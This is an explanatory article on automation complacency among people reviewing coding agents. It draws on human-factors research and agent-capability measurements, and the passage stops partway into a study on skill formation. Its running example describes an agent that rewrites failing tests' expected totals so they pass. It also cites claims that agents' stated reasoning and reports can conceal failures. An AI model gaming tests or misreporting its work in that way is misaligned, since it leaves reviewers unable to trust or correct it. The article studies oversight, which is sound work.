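# Automation complacency in human oversight of coding agents: does step-by-step monitoring keep reviewers engaged?

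## What does a person overseeing a coding agent do, and what could go wrong?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, described it in pilots and control-room operators whose equipment worked well for so long that they stopped checking it closely. Software developers and data analysts are now in a similar position. They give work to AI agents, which do most of it unaided, but a person is still responsible for the result. Many products try to help by showing the agent's work one step at a time. Whether this helps depends on what errors there are to catch.

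### One run, from request to finished change

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a programming task done. Its core is a language model, which writes out an action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then produces the next action.

Suppose a developer at an online shop tells a coding agent that the monthly sales report counts refunded orders as sales, and asks for a fix. The agent searches for the code that builds the report, opens several files and writes a short plan. It edits one function to exclude refunded orders. Then it runs the tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with expected answers. Two fail because their expected totals still include refunds. The agent replaces those totals,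 runs the tests again and stops when they all pass.

The developer receives a diff, which lists every line the agent removed or added. Teams usually put the diff inside a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the change into the shared code, with a description and room for colleagues' comments. The trace is the record of the agent's actions, their results and its commentary on them. The reviewer is the person responsible for judging this work, during the run or after it.

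The shop also gives partial refunds, and the fix mishandles them. If a customer gets 10 dollars back on a 200-dollar order, the new code throws out the whole order. No test covers that case, so no test fails. A silent defect is an error like this one, which triggers no failed test, warning or crash. Silent defects are much of the reason to have a human reviewer, since automated checks already catch the others.

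The rewritten tests also deserve some suspicion. *Position*, a paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues, argues that research on coding agents has neglected the people who use them. It points out that tests stop being independent evidence about the code when the same system writes both. The reviewer then has to check both the code and whether the tests capture what the developer wanted.

A data-analysis agent writes and runs code to answer questions about a dataset. If asked whether customers who received a discount came back more often, it loads, cleans and joins the tables, computes a comparison and returns a number, perhaps with a chart. If the cleaning step drops every customer with no second purchase date, it removes the people who never came back and makes the discount look very effective. Tests seldom help, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Wang and colleagues make the general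 point that pass-or-fail criteria are hard to define for agents working outside ordinary software engineering.

### Where a person can step in

A reviewer can get involved before a single action, during the run, or at the end. Working developers mix these, unevenly.

Before an agent acts, an approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse the action, such as deleting a folder or contacting an outside server. Wang and colleagues treat such prompts as one kind of "control point", a moment in a run when a person's answer can change what follows. In their example, an agent building a portfolio website asks the user whether the site should be dark or light, and later which styling method to use, and builds accordingly. The user has opinions about these choices, but may have none about the latest of many requests to run a command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of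 the Loop*, describe the "approval fatigue" that follows repeated requests, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Even an attentive approver can let a defect through, because an approval prompt mostly concerns whether an action is safe to take. In the refund example, the agent reads a file, edits a file, and runs the tests. Each action is harmless, so the approver could have good reasons to allow all of them and still ship the defect.

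Someone watching the run could have seen the agent overwrite the expected totals and stopped it there. Mitchell and colleagues argue that some oversight has to happen in real time, because nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance and because some actions, such as deleting files or sending out private data, are hard or impossible to undo. They also argue that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. Both claims seem right, but they are hard to reconcile, because stepping in does the most good early in a run, when the reviewer has had the least time to form a judgement.

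Reviewing the result removes the time pressure and lets the reviewer read the whole change at once. Mitchell and colleagues favour a version of this in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it as one diff, so that related edits appear together. The drawback is that the diff can be long. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real bug reports in open-source projects, Wang and colleagues found that even agents' successful patches were consistently longer than the reference fixes. The reviewer has to read the extra lines, usually with no prior knowledge of the change.

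The reviewer is often the person who asked for the work. Mitchell and colleagues stress that this is awkward because the same user wants the task finished and is supposed to look for reasons to stop it.

### What a step-by-step view looks like

A step-by-step view shows an agent's work as a sequence of steps, either live or afterwards. Designs differ considerably in what they make visible, and the refund example is a fair test of each.

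A flow diagram shows stages such as "load orders", "remove refunds" and "add up by month" as boxes joined by arrows. It suits data analysis, where much of the meaning depends on the order of operations. The label "remove refunds" is accurate, but the diagram leaves out the details of that stage, including the defect.

An action list is a running log with one line for each file the agent opened, command it ran or test that failed. The reviewer can usually expand a line to see the detail. The edit to the test file appears in this list, but it is one line among dozens and looks no more important than the others.

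Streamed reasoning is the text a model writes between actions, shown as the model writes it. It is the easiest view to read, which may be part of the problem. The refund agent might write that the expected totals are out of date and need updating, which sounds like sensible maintenance. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. They suggest that auditors compare an agent's summaries with the raw logs.

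A live screen shows the agent's terminal, editor or browser as it works. It shows almost everything the agent does but highlights very little of it. The two changed totals might be visible for only a second.

### Terms for what goes wrong

In the refund example, the reviewer shows automation complacency by merging the change once the tests pass, because the agent's last thirty changes were fine, even though the company's accounts depend on the report. A ten-second look may be enough for a new button colour. Whether a review is complacent depends on how much the reviewer checks relative to the error rate and the stakes, so it can't be judged from review time alone.

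Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Here the biased reviewer wonders about partial refunds, which a complacent reviewer would fail to do, but accepts the agent's note that the fix covers all refunds without opening the orders table to check.

Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. To have it, someone watching this run would need to notice that the agent changed two expected totals, understand that the new totals came from the code under test, and anticipate that the next test run will pass and the agent will stop. A person can notice the change without understanding it or anticipating what follows.

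The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of understanding and readiness to step in that comes from watching a task instead of doing it. When the finance team complains a month later that sales look too low, the reviewer who approved this code has to learn it from scratch to repair it. Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

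Researchers also need ways to score reviewers. Suppose they give a reviewer 50 changes and plant a defect in 10 of them. The hit rate is the share of defective changes that the reviewer flags, so flagging 6 of the 10 gives a hit rate of 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes flagged by mistake, so flagging 4 of the other 40 gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. Researchers need both rates because a reviewer who flags every change has a perfect hit rate.

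A single accuracy score also hides whether a reviewer catches faulty changes. Wang and colleagues define the verifiability of an agent's work as the expected agreement between the person's verdict $s_H$ and the true verdict $y^*$, or $V = \mathbb{E}[A(s_H, y^*)]$, where $A$ is a measure such as accuracy. On these 50 changes, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 80% of the time but catches none of the faulty ones. If only one change in 50 were faulty, the same reviewer would score 98%.

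Calibration is the match between a person's confidence and how often they are right. A reviewer who feels 90% sure of each of 20 verdicts on code changes should be right about 18 times. If they are right only 13 times, they are overconfident. This matters in practice because people largely decide when to stop reading by how confident they feel.

### How much there is to watch

The load on reviewers grows with the size of the jobs that agents take on. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks this size with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about 50 minutes. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about five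 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By Cotra's account, time horizons for software work grew by slightly under two doublings a year between 2019 and the end of 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

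The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Cotra's figure of twelve hours has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. He or she found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

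A bigger dispute concerns how well agents do real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a projection from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. The projection is that on September 1 the best models could complete tasks of 26.7 hours at a stricter standard of 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at roughly 12 and 9 minutes. Results are better at a 50% success standard. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents at OpenAI finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, though they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

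This dispute matters less to a reviewer than one might expect. If Naam is right, more runs contain errors and more of them need a careful look. If the benchmarks are right, the runs get bigger, and they go by quickly. A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working at five times the speed of a skilled professional would take nearly two and a half hours on a 12-hour task, and anyone watching the whole run would have to follow the work at that pace.

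An agent's record on one task is also an unreliable guide to how it will do on the next. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Automatic scoring also overstates agents' performance, which dropped substantially when METR graded the work holistically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. People therefore still need to review agents' work, but they usually oversee more than one agent at a time and can't watch one session closely while also watching the others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often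 in concurrent sessions.

### Two rival hypotheses

One hypothesis is that seeing each step keeps the reviewer thinking. A large change would arrive in pieces small enough to judge, an odd step would stand out, and a reviewer who had followed the sequence would still understand the work when something broke. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a version of this view as an objection to their own position, namely that better explanations, reasoning traces and richer logs will give users what they need. They agree that better tooling is necessary but consider it insufficient.

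The rival hypothesis is that visible steps reassure reviewers. A long, orderly trace looks like careful work, so reviewers assume the agent was careful, even though the trace only suggests it. Mitchell and colleagues lean towards this view. They argue that users rarely engage deeply with each detail, and that explanations can be wrong and can increase inappropriate trust.

Hit rates, false-alarm rates and confidence ratings can help distinguish between these hypotheses. Asking reviewers whether they like the display can't, since both hypotheses predict that they will. If seeing the steps keeps reviewers thinking, they should find more of the planted defects without rejecting more sound work, and they should feel more confident mainly when they are right. If the steps only reassure them, their confidence should rise while their hit rate stays the same or falls. The same display might have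 both effects. For example, a list of the agent's actions could help a reviewer notice that it rewrote the tests, but also make the reviewer more confident about its handling of partial refunds, which the list doesn't show.

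## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Which hypothesis holds for a given display depends partly on why reviewers miss errors. Breaking the work into steps might help someone trying to take in too much at once, but do nothing for someone who is bored or busy with another task. Psychologists have studied several causes of missed errors, mostly in flight simulators, radar monitoring and picture searches. They disagree about whether rarely checking a reliable machine is a mistake.

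### The flight-simulator experiments

The first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's failures came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine detected malfunctions in the simulated systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those.

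Parasuraman and colleagues varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with variable reliability.

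The groups differed in whether the routine's behaviour changed, and the constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor, so good performance alone doesn't explain why people stopped checking. One possible explanation is that people who have seen a routine miss many malfunctions and then very few keep looking because it might change again. If it never changes, they may have less to learn from checking. Detection rates can't confirm this explanation because they don't measure what participants were thinking.

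The researchers also had people do the monitoring with no other task. People then detected failures very efficiently, and variations in the routine's reliability did not affect this. So people could see and recognise the failures, but missed them when they also had tracking and fuel to manage.

A developer who has one agent running and nothing else to do is close to the single-task condition, while one who has four agents running, or one agent and a meeting, is close to the condition in which people missed failures. Concurrent sessions are already common at OpenAI. Even the single-task result probably overstates how well people would catch errors in code, because participants in the simulator mainly had to be paying attention when a malfunction occurred. The developer at the online shop could look at the edited function for a full minute and still not think of partial refunds.

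### Attention, experts and practice

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a general explanation for results like these, based on attention. A person with several tasks has to divide limited attention among them. Manual tasks, such as tracking, get attention because they go wrong at once without it. A task that a machine seems to be handling gets less because it can go unattended for a long time before anything bad happens. On this account, a complacent operator may be working hard the whole time.

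Inexperience doesn't seem to explain complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Automation bias leads to omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. In the refund example, missing the partial refunds because the agent's note lists no open problems would be an omission error. Rewriting a correct test because the agent called it outdated would be a commission error.

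This casts doubt on some common safeguards. A warning under the chat box that AI can make mistakes is an instruction, so there is little reason to expect it to help much. A second approver on a pull request may also add less protection than expected, particularly if both people read the same confident summary. But a developer who has reviewed a thousand agent changes may have had very little practice at finding defects, because most of the changes had none. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about practice is limited to "simple practice", so exercises that change what people practise on, such as planted errors, might still help.

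### Long watches

Attention can also fail when a person has only one thing to do. *Workload Transition*, a book from the National Academies Press, describes radar observers who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War, looking for blips from German U-boats. The observers had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched, and submarines passed undetected.

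The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer tick around a simulated radar dial and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They detected fewer of these jumps as the session went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and have since found it in many other tasks that require watching for occasional signals over a long period.

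The vigilance decrement is easy to confuse with complacency because both involve a person watching a screen and missing something, but Mackworth's observers had no automation to rely on. Time on watch is also a poor explanation for the difference between groups that appeared after 20 minutes in the flight simulator, because people who did nothing except monitor caught failures very efficiently. The half-hour sessions were short compared with a wartime patrol, so this doesn't rule out a decline later on.

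### Rare targets

People also miss things simply because those things are rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Wolfe and colleagues were the first visual cognition researchers to study this, in 2005. In most earlier laboratory searches, half or all of the displays contained a target. When Wolfe and colleagues made targets rarer, people became much more likely to miss them. Later work found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards.

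*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers missed at least 40% of targets in some experiments where targets appeared in at most 10% of displays. It also gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, whose targets can be as rare as 0.3%. The figures for professionals are weaker evidence that rarity causes misses, because a faint tumour or a well-hidden weapon would be hard to find however often it appeared.

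Error rates below 1% matter most for agents that are usually right. The best figures for targets this rare come from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted those 30 kinds 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, describes a logarithmic relationship, in which each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by about the same amount. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain some of the gap.

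An early explanation for why people miss rare targets was that they expect to find fewer and become readier to answer "nothing here". That should reduce false alarms as well as hits, so a reviewer would flag fewer changes, whether faulty or sound. Eye-tracking studies later found that people often never look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than a common one. A code reviewer can likewise fail to open the changed test file, or open it and miss the new totals.

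*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) suggests that bored searchers are mostly thinking about something else. The study analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

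People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the drop was larger in the group with rare targets. Once a statistical model included mind wandering, adding target frequency usually improved its predictions very little. Dewis and colleagues think rarity makes people's minds wander, which causes most of the extra misses, and that rarity also has some direct effect.

"Most" may be too strong. Each participant saw targets at only one frequency, and the models included a separate baseline accuracy for each participant, so those baselines may have absorbed some of the effect of rarity. On the other hand, Dewis and colleagues suspect that they underestimated mind wandering, because asking people about it so often probably drew their attention back to the task. If they are broadly right, rare targets and long watches reduce accuracy for the same reason, and a reviewer who sees one correct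 step after another is exposed to both.

### When is it right not to check?

All of this assumes that the person should have looked, which Moray and Inagaki questioned in 2000. Someone who has to watch several sources can't watch them all continuously, and the best strategy may be to check each one about as often as its failures and their consequences justify. A very reliable source may then need only occasional checks. A person who follows this strategy perfectly will still miss a failure now and then, so a miss doesn't by itself prove that they checked too seldom. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance, in *Complacency*, quotes their further objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

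A simple rule captures the trade-off. A check is worth making if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the item contains an error, $d$ is the chance that a check would find it, $L$ is the loss if nobody does, and $c$ is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds half of the errors, and a missed error costs 600 minutes of repair work. If 1% of items contain an error, a check saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 600 = 3 minutes on average, which is more than it costs. If 0.2% do, it saves 0.6 minutes and isn't worth making. The break-even point is one error in 150 items.

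Under these assumptions, if an agent improves from one error in 100 to one in 500, checking every item takes more time than it saves. Checking would still save time at the lower error rate if each missed error led to 6,000 minutes of lost time. It would also save time if a display cut each check to 30 seconds, as long as the quicker check still found half the errors.

I think the rule is a good definition of how much checking is enough, but a reviewer who reasons sensibly can still misapply it. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps, and a reviewer checks 1,000 steps and finds five of the ten errors. Unless the other five surface later and someone traces them back, the error rate looks like 0.5%. At that rate, each check seems to save 1.5 minutes instead of the actual 3, so the reviewer stops checking. The reviewer then finds no errors, which makes the agent seem even more reliable.

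The person who does the checking can also be different from the person who bears the loss when an error gets through. At the online shop, the developer spends 2 minutes on the check, and the finance team suffers if the sales report is wrong. If only a tenth of the loss falls on the developer, a check at an error rate of 1% saves them 0.3 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes it takes. Skipping it is then reasonable for the developer but bad for the company, and telling the developer to be more careful doesn't change that calculation.

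Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to answer this question for flight simulations like the one in the 1993 experiments. They modeled the optimal way to divide monitoring among the tasks and how much is lost by departing from it, then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, which counts against the view that all rare checking is optimal. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the data did not fit complacency as the cause of the poor monitoring.

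Oddly, the optimal strategy in their model is the same however reliable the automation is, while in the rule above a lower error rate always lowers the value of a check. The optimal strategy evidently depends a good deal on how the problem is set up, so researchers who call a reviewer complacent should state the error rate, losses and costs they assume.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

A more basic criticism is that the word "complacency" only renames the problem. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that nobody can prove them false, and that people easily apply them to situations they weren't meant for.

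*Complacency*, an article in the aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, defines the term as self-satisfaction combined with unawareness of danger, and notes that critics object to the lack of a precise definition. An investigator can't observe self-satisfaction in a log, so they can easily argue in a circle, blaming a reviewer's missed defect on complacency and then citing the missed defect as evidence of complacency.

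This criticism seems right about accident reports, but less damaging to the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues could have found the same detection rates under constant and variable reliability, which would have counted against their idea. There is also at least one worked-out mechanism, which might be wrong but is more than a label. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of human performance built from many simple linked units. The model reproduces the drop in monitoring, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effects of task complexity and of handing control back to the operator from time to time.

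Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to how people perform. In code review, researchers can record which files a reviewer opened, how many planted defects they found, and whether they looked harder when the stakes went up. Researchers can use these records to test whether the reviewer checked too little, but they need to identify the particular causes to explain why.

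### What to expect from a reviewer shown hundreds of steps

Suppose an agent's run has 300 steps, and one run in ten contains a silent defect introduced by a single step. The causes of missed errors lead to different predictions about when a reviewer will miss that step.

If competition for attention is the main cause, the reviewer's other work should matter most. The same person should find more defects when only watching one agent than when also answering messages or running several agents. A step-by-step view would help only if it drew the reviewer's attention back at the right moment. Variation in the agent's performance might also help, as it did in the simulator, but only if the reviewer can see it. For example, a reviewer who never notices an agent's accounting errors may think it is as good at accounting as it is at web pages.

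If reviewers instead miss defects because of a vigilance decrement, they should catch a defect at step 20 more often than the same defect at step 280, even with no other work to do. A live view of a long run would then be a bad design, since it requires the kind of watch on which the radar observers failed. Reviewers could avoid most of the decline by reading the finished change in ten minutes, but they would lose the chance to stop the agent midway.

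Reviewing work step by step could make errors much rarer per judgement. A reviewer who judges whole changes meets a faulty one 10% of the time, while one who judges the same work step by step meets a faulty step once in 3,000, or about 0.03% of the time. That is well below the frequency at which players of the search game found only 27% of items. Code differs from pictures, and whether people treat each step as a separate search is an open question. If they do, reviewers should miss defects from early in the run, and miss more of them as the steps get finer.

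A reviewer who samples optimally would be the easiest to recognise, because they would check most where checking saves the most time. With the earlier figures, reviewing the whole run saves at most 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 minutes on average. If that saving were spread evenly over 300 steps, it would come to six seconds per step, so a 2-minute check of every step would take ten hours to save at most half an hour. But the risk is seldom spread evenly. If three steps, say the edits to the report function and to the expected totals, carry half of it, checking each one takes 2 minutes and saves 5 on average. An optimal reviewer would check those three and skim the rest. A reviewer whose attention has drifted would be about as likely to skip the edited totals as a harmless file search.

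## Why is it hard to step in after only watching?

A reviewer who opens the right three steps out of 300 still has to understand them, which in the refund example means seeing why the two changed totals are suspect. A developer who had fixed the report by hand would be well placed to see this, because writing down an expected total requires working out what it should be. Human factors researchers have long asked whether people can get the same understanding by watching. Most laboratory evidence suggests they can't, although a more realistic experiment with professional operators found no harm from watching.

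### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder because it removes the routine work that used to prepare operators for them.

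Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has lately only monitored the plant may control it like a beginner, overshooting the target and then struggling to tell whether the plant or their own last action caused the trouble. Operators also mostly have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

Only watching also weakens operators' knowledge of the process, because people recall facts more easily when they use them often, and learn them properly only by acting on them and seeing what happens. Operators also keep a running mental picture of what the plant is doing, made up mostly of predictions and decisions they have already worked out. That picture takes time to build, so someone who has to step in at once must act without it. Bainbridge noted that operators might come into the control room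 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge thought that designers who asked people to monitor a computer's decisions were asking for something impossible. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. To check the details, the operator would need the computer to use methods and work at a pace that a person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace back through the sequence to find where the disagreement starts. A coding agent that works several times faster than a person creates the same problem, although the reviewer can go back through its trace later.

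One classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down instrument readings. Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "allow" on an approval prompt takes even less thought.

Bainbridge also speculated that operators may learn little about how a plant works if its display is so clear that they take it in without thinking. Memory research at the time suggested that people remember information better the more they have had to process its meaning. Such a display would still help with fast reactions, so Bainbridge said the best choice would depend on the task. The flow diagram of the refund fix is this kind of display. A reviewer can take in "load orders, remove refunds, add up by month" in two seconds, and has no reason to wonder what counts as a refund.

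*Ironies of Automation* argues from scattered studies and examples, and it doesn't measure how large any of these effects are. Its most uncomfortable point for software is that later generations of operators may never acquire the skills that automated plants depend on. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring those plants. Similarly, many of the people now reviewing agents' code learned to program by writing it themselves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

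### Seeing the information without using it

Twelve years later, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. The amount of control varied. Participants chose for themselves, chose with the system's advice, or had the system act only if they agreed, act unless they objected, or choose and act alone. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to make the decisions unaided.

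People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The loss was in comprehension, the second of the three levels of situation awareness. Participants still perceived the basic facts about as well as before, but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for their goals.

This helps narrow down the cause. Automation could reduce awareness because people stop paying attention, because the machine gives them less feedback, or because they take in information passively when they no longer have to use it. Either of the first two should have made people do worse on the facts as well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

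This result is discouraging for step-by-step views. A list of actions or a live screen mainly helps people perceive what the agent is doing, and perception had already held up. If the result carries over to code, even a complete display won't restore much understanding when the agent makes every decision. Asking the reviewer to predict the new totals before seeing them might help more.

The delay after the failure shows that people were slow to resume the task, but a slow reviewer can still be a good one. Reviewers also make a decision, which is whether to accept the change. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, however, Kaber and Endsley (1997) distinguished people who wait for a critical event from "passive information processors", who follow what another controller does and accept or reject it. This second description fits a code reviewer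 well. They argued that people in this role often perform badly when they have to intervene, because they have done none of the planning, choosing and carrying out that would have kept their understanding current.

### Which part of the work should a person keep?

Kaber and Endsley wanted to find out which parts of control matter, so they divided it into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the human, the computer or both. A developer who writes a plan and has an agent carry it out still generates and selects the options. A developer who picks from several plans that the agent proposes selects an option but doesn't generate any. A developer who types a request and comes back an hour later has handed nearly all of the control to the agent.

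Thirty students tried the ten levels of automation in a simple computer game. They had to eliminate as many coloured boxes as possible before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times for a minute each time, and in the other two, the game froze at random moments so the researchers could ask about the situation.

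While the automation worked, players dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated strategies together, perhaps because this gave them too much to do. In programming, a similar division of labour would be for the developer to decide what to build and how, and for the agent to type the code.

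The arrangement that worked best in normal play did not necessarily prepare people best for a failure. In a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society (*Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, 2000), Endsley reported that people were slowest to recover when the system let them queue up tasks in advance. Queuing tasks this way may be the closest match to how developers now use agents. A developer who writes five requests before lunch has made real decisions about each one, but has no part in what happens next.

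The results on awareness are mixed, however. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported higher awareness when the computer selected the options, roughly the opposite of what the navigation experiment suggests. People still recovered less well after a failure when they had no part in implementing the actions. Awareness may have been higher because choosing among options takes attention, which people could instead give to the rest of the situation. Likewise, a developer who isn't busy writing a function may notice that the whole approach is wrong. These results also mean that researchers can't assume a display that improves awareness will make people better at taking over, or the reverse.

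### The lumberjack effect and its critics

Single experiments like these are small and use different tasks, so the overall pattern matters more. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the general rule that with a higher degree of automation, people and machines together perform better while everything works and worse when the automation fails. The rule is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller trees are, the harder they fall. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how far its role extends from gathering information to acting on it.

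The main support for this rule is the same group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. A score of 1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 means that it always went with worse ones. The average score was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance when people had to resume the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness.

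Automation that only gathered and analysed information did relatively little harm, but performance after a failure dropped most steeply once the automation also chose what to do. The average score across that boundary was −0.90. The researchers explained that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation in a way that receiving an analysis doesn't. By this standard, a tool that highlights suspicious lines of code is on the safer side of the boundary, while a coding agent, which chooses its actions and carries them out, is well past it. Showing the reviewer each step doesn't change this, because it gives them more information but no more say in what the agent does.

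The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two of them measured how people did when they resumed the task by hand. The scores also record only the direction of a difference, so a small drop counts as much as a large one, and most participants were students. The meta-analysis also checked whether clearer displays of what the automation was doing reduced the drop in performance, which would have favoured step-by-step views. It found no sign that they did, but there were too few experiments to rule it out.

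A test with professionals had different results. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed operating crews run realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with several degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, and the study found no effect on their workload or their handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be careful about applying the lumberjack rule outside simple laboratory tasks.

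In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation in this study never failed. A computer system helped the crews run test procedures, and the failure was a valve in the plant that didn't close. A working support system might well help people manage a broken valve. The lumberjack rule is about what happens when the support system itself disappears or gives wrong advice.

Wickens and colleagues also disputed the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

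The objection about the valve is the most relevant to coding agents. The nuclear crews' results are good news for a developer whose agent helps diagnose a crashed server, because that developer is in the same position as the crews. But a reviewer looking for a defect that the agent introduced has to catch the automation's own mistake, which the study didn't test. The study still shows that the harm isn't inevitable, at least for trained professionals following familiar procedures. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't deduce performance in one from data on the other. If they're right, researchers can't settle how well people review code by using a game with coloured boxes or a reactor simulator, and the best evidence will come from watching programmers.

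### Do programmers learn less when AI writes the code?

The experiments so far mostly concern awareness of a single situation, whereas Bainbridge also worried about long-term knowledge. A reviewer who never learned how something works has nothing to recall, however closely they watch.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with a randomised experiment at Anthropic. They recruited 52 developers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them were given short programming tasks using Trio. A random half could use an AI assistant that could write the code for them, and the others worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used.

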